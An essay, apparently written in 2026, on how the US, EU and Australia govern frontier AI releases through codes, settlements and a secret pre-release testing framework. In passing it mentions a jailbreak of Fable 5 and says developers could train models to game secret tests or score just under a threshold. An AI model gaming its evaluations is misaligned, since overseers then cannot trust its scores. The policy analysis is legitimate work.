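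Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left. The plant restarted in 1989. The institute had known about the problems first, but its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

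Reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns and other serious events in the decade after the institute's founding. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute. The institute's inspections can also fail. Neither it nor the regulator caught the acid damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers in 2002 found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

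### Codes that Australia's regulator can replace

Australia gives its regulator more control over what a code contains. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight parts of the online industry, such as social media, search engines and app stores. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can register a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code applies to every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it. If a draft is not good enough, the commissioner can write a mandatory standard to replace it.

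In June 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five codes on illegal material such as child sexual abuse images. She delayed her decision on the search engine code because companies had begun adding generative AI to search engines after the associations drafted it, and she registered a revised version that September. She rejected two other drafts, one for messaging services and one for a broad group of websites and file-storage services, because neither committed companies firmly enough to detecting known abuse material. She wrote standards for both groups instead, which took effect in December 2024. One of the standards also covers some generative AI services and websites that distribute AI models.

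A company that breaks a registered code first gets a written direction to comply. If it ignores the direction, a court can impose a penalty of up to about A$50 million. The commissioner can enforce a standard in court without giving a direction first.

### What separates the codes that worked

| Code | Who checks compliance | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The firm itself | Nothing, in practice |
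| Nuclear operators' institute | Visiting inspectors from the institute and other operators | Embarrassment before peers, higher insurance costs, a regulator that can close the plant |
| Australian online safety codes | The eSafety Commissioner | A direction, then a large penalty |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | The firm must prove compliance another way, and can be fined for breaking the Act |

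The evidence from chemicals and nuclear power suggests that outside inspection and a real penalty matter more than the wording of the promises. Responsible Care had detailed management practices but no outside inspection or real penalty. The nuclear institute had no legal power, but its inspectors visited the plants and the regulator could act on serious failures. The Australian codes also have penalties, but there is still little evidence on whether the codes have reduced the harm they address.

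Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are few of them, they understand each other's technology, and a disaster caused by one could bring restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers, so each has more to lose than a nuclear operator does by showing its weaknesses to the others, and each could gain from a rival's shutdown. An AI code would therefore depend more on government inspectors than the nuclear institute did. The EU has given its inspectors the necessary access, but it may not be able to hire enough of them.

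### The costs of a shared code

Shared codes take a long time to write. The EU code took more than nine months from the first meeting to publication, while Commerce and Anthropic settled in 18 days. Australia's two replacement standards took effect 18 months after the commissioner rejected the industry's drafts. Codes can also fall behind the technology, as the search engine draft did. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review its code at least every two years, and developers now release several generations of models in that time. An emergency power can cover the gap, provided officials must justify each use under the general rule.

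Large firms can dominate the drafting of a code because they have the most relevant knowledge and can pay people to attend every meeting. In 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big model developers could attend special workshops with the drafters of the EU code, while most other participants had far less access. Some contact of this kind was unavoidable because the drafters needed to know what developers could do. But a code at least lets a company's competitors and critics see drafts and object, while a deal with one company is negotiated with that company alone.

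Drafters who need signatures also have a reason to weaken the terms until the most reluctant firm will accept them. The EU limited this problem by making the duties apply to everyone. Meta could refuse to sign but would still be bound by the law, so the drafters did not have to satisfy Meta. They still let each developer decide how much risk was acceptable, which may have been necessary to get so many others to sign. Australia's commissioner could address the problem more directly by rejecting a weak draft and writing the rule herself. To do the same for AI models, a regulator would need enough technical staff to write a workable threshold without the developers' agreement.

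## Effects on competitors

When Commerce settled with Anthropic on June 30, 2026, no rival developer had joined the talks or signed anything. Yet OpenAI had already limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. Other developers may change their behaviour because they fear the same treatment, or because officials start to expect the same promises from everyone. Those promises burden some firms much more than others. Negotiated standards can also help competitors by restricting only the developer that agreed to them.

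### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its release.

OpenAI complied, and on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it gave about 20 companies access to the model's three versions, of which Sol is the strongest. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which companies were included. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had to approve each customer,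 which OpenAI had not anticipated. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI objected publicly on the day of the launch. It did not want this process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought that was the quickest way to a broad release.

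Commerce's testing body, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the administration had given OpenAI approval. OpenAI had already announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

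Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 comparable to the one in Amazon's report on Fable 5. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found bugs in the software behind Chrome and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. The request is therefore consistent with an administration official's statement in June that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government. If the government made the request because of the model's capability, OpenAI could not have avoided it by copying Anthropic's repair.

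The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic worked as an "implicit threat" to every later model. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it says OpenAI must have noticed what happened to its competitor. OpenAI's explanation partly supports this, since the company evidently expected that a refusal would delay the broad release.

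But OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House staff in early June. The company already thought it might have to stagger the launch. In May, Axios had reported that leading developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed testing agreements with Commerce. The shutdown probably strengthened a fear developers already had. Any claim about how OpenAI would have acted if Fable 5 had stayed online is an inference.

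Google followed a similar course in the autumn:

| Model | Government's role | Who could use it meanwhile | Period of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Ordered restrictions after launch | Nobody outside Anthropic | June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | About 20 companies | June 26 to July 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Received early access, which Google called voluntary | Vetted cybersecurity experts | September 30 to October 13 |

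Google limited the launch of Argon (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*), then announced its general release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At the end of October, Google gave its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). They got it through the Fairwind Program, which Google had introduced on September 2 for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

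All three leading American developers have now used staged releases for models with strong hacking abilities. They may be responding to government pressure, or they may consider these models dangerous, as Anthropic did in April when it restricted Mythos Preview without a government order. Google's launches are consistent with either explanation.

### Settlements as precedent

Even without a threat, other firms may treat one company's settlement as a guide. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog described how this happened with the Federal Trade Commission in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). The commission had brought privacy cases since the late 1990s, and companies settled nearly all of them. Judges had therefore written hardly any decisions on the subject, so lawyers studied the settlements instead.

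Each complaint listed the practices the FTC objected to, and each order listed what the company had to do. If the FTC objected in several complaints to companies storing customers' card numbers unencrypted, a lawyer for a retailer it had never investigated would advise the retailer to encrypt its own. Solove and Hartzog concluded that these agreements shaped American privacy practice more than almost any privacy statute.

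Such settlements do not legally bind other firms. Federal law lets the FTC seek civil penalties from a firm that knowingly engages in a practice the commission has already condemned in an order against someone else, but not if that order was a consent order. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered what other firms could learn from settlements when it ruled in the FTC's case against Wyndham, a hotel company that hackers had breached three times. The judges thought earlier consent orders gave Wyndham little help in understanding the law, because firms admit no liability in such orders and each order deals with one firm's future conduct. They found the FTC's complaints more useful, since an earlier one had listed many of the failings the FTC alleged at Wyndham.

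The promises Anthropic made in the June 2026 settlement are something like an order, but the settlement has nothing like a complaint setting out the government's objections. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, and officials later gave several conflicting ones. A rival can therefore copy Anthropic's promises without knowing what Anthropic did wrong. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, is harsher, and contends that nobody knows the requirements for approval and that even the administration does not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a model at Mythos's level.

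Rivals could still learn how to conduct the talks. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sent technical staff to Washington and accepted a list of approved users, although officials may have asked each company separately to do so.

A precedent can also spread terms that no law would support. A developer losing money during a shutdown may promise more than the government could lawfully demand, and if officials then treat that promise as normal, the next developer has to start bargaining from there. Anthropic offered staff and computing power for shared government priorities, which a company of its size can afford.

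### What the same terms cost a smaller firm

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from an expense that it also has to pay, as long as the expense hurts its competitors more. Raising competitors' production costs benefits the firm as soon as they raise their prices or sell less, even if they stay in business, whereas cutting its own prices to drive them out immediately loses money that it may never recover.

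Suppose every frontier developer had to keep a compliance team that cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual sales. For one with $500 million, it is 10% of revenue and could equal its entire profit. If the large developer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $100 million in new sales to pay for its team. It would get that by taking a fifth of the small developer's sales.

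Other costs fall less heavily on small firms. A two-week launch delay costs a large developer far more money than a small one, though the small one may have less cash to get through it. Automated testing may be fairly cheap. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia graphics processor to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost over $1.4 million. But a startup would find it harder to spare its best engineers for two weeks of talks in Washington.

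Daniel Lyons predicted this problem a month before the shutdown in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than startups. He noted that Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing scheme, and quoted the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

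Lyons's prediction about mandatory licensing may not apply to most startups. The testing process in the June executive order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities, which few small firms can train. Under a threshold like this, a small developer is exempt until its model is good enough to compete with the leaders. Firms trying to catch up are most at risk because they must then bear the full cost of compliance at once.

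A developer's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic asked for rules that would apply to every frontier developer, but a company worried about safety and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would both ask for that. Checking whether a proposed rule demands something that only the leading firms have is more useful. For example, a small developer could look for a cheaper safeguard if a rule required only that the safeguard be tested, but not if the rule required Anthropic's type of classifier.

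### Who gets a new model first

Approving which customers can use a model also affects competition in other industries. A security company with early access to a powerful model can find flaws that its competitors miss, and can sell this service before they do. Until the summer of 2026, developers chose these early users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak.

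The executive order of June 2 gave the government a say in which "trusted partners" get early access. Vigliarolo (2026) reported that day in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that this worried policy experts. By the end of the month, officials had influenced two such lists. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. The criteria for choosing OpenAI's customers were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

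In mid-July, CNBC reported that this would become the usual practice, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched that week, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

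The evidence that officials influenced the two June lists is much stronger than the evidence for a permanent approval system, which consists of anonymous sources and a prediction about future launches. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration completed its testing framework in August but shared the details only with selected companies. Those developers can prepare for the government's tests while they are still training a model, which gives them an advantage over developers without the details.

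The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such a system to give one political party an advanced model before an election and deny it to the other, or to block one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical. The Center argues that without published criteria, an excluded firm would have trouble proving favouritism.

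Developers that choose which organisations to admit may favour their investors and biggest customers, just as officials may favour political allies. Lyons praises Project Glasswing as an example of how responsible AI development should work, but Amazon is both a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic. Whether developers or officials choose, a rule admitting any organisation that meets published security requirements would limit favouritism.

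### Secret deals and the fear of better terms

A developer that negotiates alone cannot be sure what terms the next developer will get. Economists have studied a similar problem among suppliers who make secret contracts with competing customers. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed it in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), as did Preston McAfee and Marius Schwartz in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (1994).

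Suppose a supplier sells a patented part to two manufacturers, who use one part in each gadget and have no other costs. The price of a gadget in dollars is 12 minus the number sold in thousands. Total profit is highest, at $36,000, when the manufacturers together sell 6,000 gadgets at $6 each. The supplier would like to sell each manufacturer 3,000 parts for $18,000 and keep all the profit.

But once the first manufacturer has signed, the supplier can do better by selling the second one 4,500 parts. The price of a gadget drops to $4.50, and the second manufacturer takes in $20,250, nearly all of which the supplier can charge for the parts. The first manufacturer takes in only $13,500 from parts that cost it $18,000.

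A careful manufacturer expects this and refuses to pay $18,000. If both manufacturers are careful, each buys 4,000 parts and pays at most $16,000. The supplier receives $32,000 instead of $36,000 because nobody believes its promise to restrain itself.

A developer that negotiates with a government accepts stricter safeguards and provides staff and access in exchange for permission to sell its model. If the next developer gets the same permission with looser safeguards, customers tired of blocked requests may switch to it. Suppose returning to the market is worth $1.2 billion to the first developer if its rivals face equal terms, and $800 million if they get easier ones. If it considers the two equally likely, it should accept terms costing at most $1 billion. Officials lose $200 million of possible concessions because the developer does not trust them to treat its rivals equally.

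The analogy is weaker when it comes to incentives. The supplier makes more money by breaking its implied promise, while an official who accepts weaker safeguards gets a more dangerous model on the market. Political pressure or a wish to keep up with China may still tempt the official, but less reliably than profit tempts the supplier.

The manufacturers can also refuse the parts and lose nothing, but a developer under a halting order loses money every day, and more if its rivals stay online and take its customers. Its eagerness to settle can outweigh its fear of unequal terms. That fear should matter more in voluntary testing, which a developer can refuse. So far this is theory, since no public evidence shows that a developer has offered the government less because it feared unequal terms.

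### Whether an equal-terms clause helps

A contract can entitle the first firm to any better terms that a later one receives. McAfee and Schwartz found that such a clause often fails to protect a supplier's first customer. In the gadget example, the first manufacturer could swap its contract for the second manufacturer's and buy 4,500 parts for $20,250. But if both sold 4,500 gadgets, the price would fall to $3, and the first manufacturer would take in only $13,500. It would lose $6,750, compared with $4,500 if it kept its original contract.

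The clause would work better for a simple term in an intervention standard than for a package of terms. If Commerce gave a later developer 14 days to repair a jailbreak instead of 7, Anthropic could claim the longer deadline without giving anything up. Packages are harder to compare. Commerce might accept a looser classifier from a rival that also lent the department computing power, and Anthropic might want the looser classifier without lending the computing power.

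An equal-terms clause would also make officials more reluctant to grant concessions, since they would have to extend them to everyone. This would discourage favours to well-connected companies, but also sensible exceptions for small ones. Developers cannot claim terms they do not know about, so the terms would have to be disclosed in some form, at least to the other developers.

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract in February 2026, Altman reportedly wrote that the company was asking the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. The contract covered military purchases, so it is only a rough parallel to a standard for halting models. The request had no legal force, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few days later.

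Under equal terms, some companies would also have given up more than others. OpenAI was willing to accept contract language that relied largely on existing legal limits, while Anthropic had insisted on keeping its own bans. Similarly, a classifier that blocks questions about software flaws hurts a company that sells to programmers much more than one that sells mostly to novelists.

### Burdens that rivals escape

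While Fable 5 was offline, its users could turn to rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, but the settlement did not require any other developer to make a similar change.

Transformer suspected that the administration was less afraid of the model than eager to hurt Anthropic, a company it disliked. Officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within two weeks, which is evidence against that. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to mean that the policy covered the whole industry and did not single out Anthropic. But Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict models that people were already using and threatened it with penalties, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. The timing explains some of this difference, but not why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

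Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, told Politico that the industry wanted to avoid "a one-off license process". But industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on other companies too, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said in the same story that the administration had brought about "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". His concern was reasonable in late June, but GPT-5.6 reached the public two weeks later and Google released Argon in October.

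Critics on the left and right largely agree that the United States now has an informal licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Roytburg and Nolan that it had "no consistent rules". The critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Lyons would leave safety to developers and to lawsuits after harm occurs. His approach would spare startups the cost of approval, but would let a developer gain customers by taking risks that its rivals refuse. The administration denies that it has created a licensing system, since its executive order disclaims licensing and it regards all the testing as voluntary.

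No American rule of this kind applies directly to Chinese developers. The Commerce Department can stop an American company from exporting its model, but it cannot withdraw a model that a Chinese company runs in China. If that company publishes the model's weights, people can run their own copies, and no government can recall them all.

On July 17, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", although he had defended the controls on Anthropic a month earlier. The June restrictions can hardly explain Kimi K3's performance, because Moonshot must have begun work on it long before, but they could affect who buys it. Foreign customers had lost access to Fable 5 overnight, and *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s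 latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) warned that the order might damage American AI exports when other countries already wanted to depend less on American technology. The consultancy RANE predicted that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Neither forecast measures sales that American companies have actually lost.

Chinese competition could also change how a standard applies to American models. Under a trigger based on Anthropic's draft severity scale, a downloadable Chinese model as capable as Fable 5 would make another shutdown of Fable less likely. If officials instead acted on capability alone, as they appear to have done with GPT-5.6, they could keep an American model off the market while attackers used a Chinese one.

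## Who can read the rules

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met a group of AI companies to go over a new framework for testing frontier models before release. The administration has not published the framework, so a developer that did not attend cannot tell whether it covers its next model. Some secrecy about dangerous models is sensible, but the damage it does depends on whether officials are withholding a rule, an agreement, the evidence in a case, or a decision.

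### The rule, the agreement, the evidence and the decision

The rule sets out when officials may act and how. An agreement records what one developer has promised and what it gets in return. The evidence is what officials know about a particular model, such as a jailbreak report or a test result. The decision is the order and the reasons for it.

| | What the public has from the June 2026 shutdown | Who most needs it |
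|---|---|---|
| Rule | The phrase "unacceptable risk" | Developers, legislators, allied governments |
| Agreement | Two versions that differ | Rivals, customers |
| Evidence | Mostly Anthropic's account | The developer, courts, independent testers |
| Decision and reasons | Letters that reporters saw, without reasons for the original order | Customers, courts, other developers |

A developer can't plan to comply with a rule it can't read. Allied governments also need to be able to read the rule. British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else in June, and a ministry that runs services on an American model has good reason to ask what could cause that model to be switched off.

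Customers and rivals have their own reasons to read the agreement. In Lutnick's version of the restoration terms, Anthropic must report any malicious activity to the government, and a company whose staff use Claude would want to know what that includes. Rivals want to check that no other developer got better terms.

If officials keep their evidence secret, the public hears mainly from the developer. Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's jailbreak report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the report look minor. The government's testers at CAISI could have corrected any errors, but the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. When the government doesn't explain a decision, courts have little to review and other developers can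 learn little from it.

### What is known about the August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline in the June executive order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, but a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful were in the briefing room. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia sent staff.

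People briefed at the meetings described some of the contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- Nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them.
- During a 30-day review, few employees could use the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access.
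- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, not a single office.

The officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release, not early versions.

Publishing the framework might not reveal which models it covers. Under the executive order, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on whether a model meets the threshold, as Mondaq explains.

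Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A developer could apparently avoid the review by giving its model away, though few would want to lose the income. According to Fortune, smaller and open-source developers fear that frameworks like this will entrench closed models that customers regard as approved by the government.

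### Questions only the text can answer

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer preparing a launch would have more questions:

- How far ahead of existing models must a new one be to count as state of the art, and does an update to a covered model need another review?
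- When do the 30 days begin, does a repair restart them, and can officials ask for longer?
- Who decides if the reviewing officials disagree?
- Who chooses the "trusted partners" that get early access, and can an allied government be one?
- Does completing the review protect the developer from a later halting order?

A developer that doesn't know whether the framework covers its model can make the wrong choice for both itself and the government. Suppose a 30-day delay for review would cost a small developer $60 million. If it skips the review and the framework does cover its model, officials halt the model for 60 days, which costs the developer $120 million.

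A developer that puts the chance of coverage at 40% expects to lose $48 million by skipping the review. That is less than the review would cost, so it skips, and officials may miss a model they wanted to test. At 60%, the expected loss from skipping rises to $72 million, which is more than the review would cost. The developer then submits the model, and officials may spend a month on one that did not concern them. If the developer could read the threshold, it would submit the model only if the framework covered it, and would save $24 million on average in either case.

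The developer could also ask whether the framework covers a model it is developing. The White House designed the framework partly to help companies find this out, but doing so will be easier for companies that already know the officials and have seen the text.

### Attempts to obtain it

By late summer, several senators had asked the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators wrote in October to ask how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology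 (Fortune, 2026).

On August 7, the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. On September 1, it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch now chooses, without outside oversight, which companies can release their products and which customers get them. California state senator Josh Becker and others filed declarations in support.

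The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on October 30 officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, despite a September agreement with the group.

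Officials had to list the records and their grounds for withholding them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (privileged) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
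| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling developers which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

In July a White House official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with emails in which officials cleared particular partners, starting the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. Officials also wrote that they took the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted, which fits the report that OpenAI proposed its early users and the government responded.

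Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework and the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The government cited only the draft executive order as its legal authority. A president can direct federal agencies to run a voluntary programme with little more than such an order, but could not use it to make developers take part. Officials listed no terms for Gold Eagle.

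### Whether the exemptions fit

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6, and none has surfaced since. A judge can read the seven pages privately before deciding.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified, and judges rarely second-guess them on national security. But in August an official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the administration would not share material widely merely because it was unclassified. If the framework was unclassified then, Exemption 1 applies only if officials classified it later. Classification rules allow this even after a FOIA request, but only if a senior official directs it and considers each document separately. If the framework was already classified on August 4, everyone who saw it at the meetings should have had a security clearance.

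For Exemption 3, officials cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it is an awkward fit for a framework that the government wrote. The Justice Department lists the secrecy laws that courts have accepted under this exemption, and marks some that one court accepted and another rejected.

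Exemption 5 covers internal advice and drafts, so it fits the draft executive order well. It is a weaker basis for withholding a finished framework, particularly one that officials have reviewed with companies. In a 2001 case about water rights in the Klamath River basin, the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover papers exchanged with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests.

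Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, became much broader in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. Under a test dating from 1974, the government generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

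Unannounced customer lists pass this test easily, but names that a developer has already advertised, like some of Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners, do not. The information must also have come from outside the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose which banks had received emergency loans, because the loan records did not exist until the Fed approved each loan. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about a list of partners that officials approved.

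The government did not claim Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, for the framework itself. Developers may have given officials trade secrets, but the government did not cite them as its reason for withholding the framework.

Even if parts of the framework are exempt, FOIA requires officials to release any other parts they can reasonably separate. Officials say they can't separate any. That is hard to believe of the clause on open models, which Axios described in August.

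### Export and foreign-investment law

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but not from FOIA. Another clause, however, requires Commerce to withhold information that it obtains through licence applications, investigations and its other export operations, including the licences themselves, unless the Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. This clause protects a company's file, but it does not clearly protect a general threshold that Commerce wrote itself.

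The clause does not let Commerce keep that information from Congress. The chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand it, though the committee must normally keep it confidential. Representative Meeks, who complained in July about policy being made by private letter, is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and could use this power to ask for the June file.

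Foreign-investment law also exempts companies' CFIUS filings from FOIA, but permits disclosure to Congress and, where national security requires it, to allied governments. The public can read TikTok's draft agreement only because it became part of a court record. Officials can still publicise breaches, and in 2024 they announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violations of its mitigation agreement, some of which involved unauthorised access to sensitive data.

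A company facing an order has a stronger claim to the evidence than the public does. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A developer could make the same argument about a halting order, since the limits on court review of export controls don't bar constitutional claims. If the developer won, it would get to see the evidence, but others might not.

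### What investors learn

The export clause binds officials but not the company that receives their letter. In August 2022, the US Commerce Department privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. Within days, Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and warned that about $400 million in sales was at risk.

Anthropic was still a private company when it received its own letter. On June 1, eleven days before the shutdown, it had submitted a draft registration for a share offering. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for a government willing to switch off the company's main product overnight.

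The public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26. Its risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. It also said it might face "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It listed limits on serving customers linked to China and on deploying models among possible future rules, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

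Business Standard describes a passage in the prospectus about the June shutdown, covering the restrictions and their removal, but does not mention the promises Anthropic made in return. Those promises matter to investors because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its word.

Securities law will make some future deals public. A listed American company must generally report a major agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days, but only if the agreement creates enforceable rights or duties. Voluntary commitments would probably not qualify. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, also requires prompt disclosure of news likely to affect the share price, which would normally include another shutdown. But companies may not put classified information in their share-offering documents, so investors could learn that Anthropic had lost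 a product without learning what threshold it had crossed.

### How far the case for secrecy reaches

Officials have strong reasons to withhold technical evidence. A working jailbreak prompt is useful to an attacker until the developer blocks it, and sometimes it still works on other models after that. Test questions also need to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the score meaningless. Releasing intelligence about who is exploiting a flaw could expose the source.

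A trigger reveals much less. If the government announced that it would restrict any model able to write a working browser exploit by itself, attackers would learn little, since developers already publish how well their models do at such tasks. The one serious exception is a threshold based on what it would take to break into particular government systems, because the exact figure could point to a weakness. In that case, officials could publish a broader trigger and keep the calculation secret.

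Developers might also design a model to score just under a published threshold. But frontier developers are the best able to do this, and officials already share the classified threshold with developers where they think it appropriate. Hiding it from everyone else does not stop the developers who have been told. The Federal Reserve had a similar concern about its annual stress tests of large banks. For years it published the hypothetical recession it tested banks against, the capital each bank needed and the results, but kept the full details of its loss models secret so that banks could not tailor their investments to them. In 2025 it proposed publishing the models as well.

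Trade secrecy would justify removing details of model weights, unreleased designs and private customer lists from an agreement before publication, but not hiding a repair deadline or the developer's duty to report misuse.

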